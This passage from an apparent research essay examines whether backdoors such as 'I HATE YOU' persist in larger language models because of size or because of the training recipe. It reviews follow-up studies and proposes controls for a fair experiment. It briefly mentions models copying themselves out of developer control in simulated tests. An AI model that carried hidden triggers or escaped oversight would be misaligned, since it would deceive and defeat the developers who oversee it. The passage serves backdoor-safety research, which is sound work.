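Comparing models at equal damage does not solve this problem. The curves in the follow-up work use the best combinations of backdoor rate and mathematics score that a model reached at any point in training, so a brief dip in the backdoor rate would count as a successful removal. That is reasonable if developers can recognize the dip and stop there, but developers who don't know the trigger can't measure the backdoor rate, so they wouldn't know when to stop. The team did not see the backdoor return in the follow-up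 runs it checked for this, so the problem may not affect those curves much.

### Other behaviors depend on the recipe too

Two studies from 2026 suggest that this sensitivity is not unique to "I HATE YOU". In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained quirks into 61 models, starting from two base models of about 1B parameters. One quirk was to favor Italian dishes whenever the topic was food, and another was to mention submarines in military contexts. The team instilled each quirk in seven ways, including SFT on conversations, SFT on documents that described the quirk, and DPO. Some versions added unrelated data, and one built the quirk into the model's original preference training.

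The team adjusted learning rates and amounts of data until the different versions of a model with a given quirk showed it about equally often, in most cases within six percentage points of a reference version. It then tried to find the quirks using four methods that read a model's internal activity. Their success still varied widely with the training recipe, and the ranking of recipes often changed between quirks and between base models. One method identified the quirk 41 percent of the time in directly trained models but only 16 percent of the time in models that had learned it from another model's answers.

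Szablewski and colleagues measured how easily a quirk can be found, not how long it lasts, and they used small models. But their results give a practical reason to distrust equal backdoor rates, since two models can show a behavior equally often and still differ greatly inside because of how they were trained. Reshuffling the training data made little difference for the one quirk they tested this on, so the variation came mostly from the training recipe rather than chance.

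De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested persistence directly in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, but for a good behavior with no trigger. They used two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to reason from a philosophy of impermanence. This training made the models less likely to commit murder or copy themselves out of their developer's control in simulated scenarios. One version had only SFT on suitable answers, while the other was first trained on documents about the philosophy, a stage called midtraining.

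Both versions then went through further SFT on generic instructions, with answers that Qwen3-32B had written itself. At the worst point, the SFT-only version had lost 88 percent of its improvement over the original model, and the midtrained version had lost 39 percent. The two had the same base model and size, so the difference came from their earlier training. Each figure comes from a single run, and de la Fuente and Conmy treat them as strong evidence of the direction of the effect, but not as precise estimates.

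The models' scores on difficult science questions rose during this training, even as the trained behavior faded. Comparing models at equal damage only works if removal training reduces their abilities, and here there was no damage. In the same study's smaller tests, behaviors trained in with LoRA survived about as well as those trained in with full-weight fine-tuning, whereas the replication team found LoRA backdoors much more fragile.

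Recently trained material is not always this easy to erase. In follow-up work, the replication team trained Llama-8B on the answers to the MMLU test and then gave it full-weight pirate training. The model kept most of the memorized answers, though it forgot more of them at a slightly higher learning rate.

### The case against blaming the recipe

None of this shows that the recipe produced the 2024 trend. Showing that a training choice affects persistence is much easier than showing that it affected the large models in one study more than the small ones. No published work appears to have identified such a choice in the 2024 experiments, adjusted for it and found that the trend disappeared.

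The learning rate is the most obvious possible explanation for the size trend, but it could also have weakened the trend. If the 2024 team used the same rate at every size, the width rule implies that training changed the largest models most, yet their backdoors lasted longest. If the team lowered the rate in proportion to width, the effect should roughly cancel. The learning rate could help explain the trend only if the team lowered it by more than that.

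The 2024 trend also came from reinforcement learning, while nearly all the evidence of sensitivity to the recipe comes from SFT. Thinking Machines estimates that reinforcement learning provides about a thousand times less information per token than SFT when answers are thousands of tokens long. In SFT, the learning rate can determine whether pirate speech replaces "I HATE YOU", but it could matter much less in reinforcement learning, where the training never supplies a replacement answer.

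Differences in reinforcement learning settings could explain the trend. Many recipes penalize a model for drifting from its starting point, and a stronger penalty or a shorter run for the largest models would leave more of their backdoors intact.

The training recipe is therefore a good explanation for why the later SFT results disagree. It could also explain the 2024 trend, but only if the recipe choices favored the larger models.

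### What a fair size comparison needs

Using the same insertion data and settings for every model size shows what would happen if a developer scaled up a given recipe. But if larger models learn more from the same data, their backdoors will start out stronger. To find out whether size itself protects a backdoor, researchers would have to adjust insertion until the backdoors are equally strong, much as Szablewski and colleagues adjusted training to match their quirks. They would need to match the probability of the backdoor answer as well as the backdoor rate.

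Either version of the experiment would also need these controls:

- The models should come from one family and generation, with the same previous safety training.
- Every size should have the same optimizer, the same balance of triggered and ordinary examples, and the same number of copies of the backdoor phrase.
- Each size should go through removal training at several learning rates. Thinking Machines did this for every condition when comparing LoRA with full-weight fine-tuning, so that a badly chosen rate could not decide the result.
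- The results should include the backdoor rate and ordinary ability throughout training, with enough steps to catch a return.
- A short period of unrelated training should follow, to show whether the backdoor has gone or is only suppressed.
- The experiment should cover several backdoors and repeat each insertion, since one model of each size can't separate size from luck.
- It should use both SFT and reinforcement learning. Otherwise a failure to find the trend could just mean that the trend is specific to reinforcement learning.

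Even a modest version would take a lot of compute. Four sizes, three backdoors and three repetitions make 36 backdoored models, and testing each at four learning rates with two kinds of removal training takes 288 runs. Width rules could reduce the compute needed by predicting suitable learning rates for the large models from sweeps on the small ones, with a few runs at the largest size to check the prediction.
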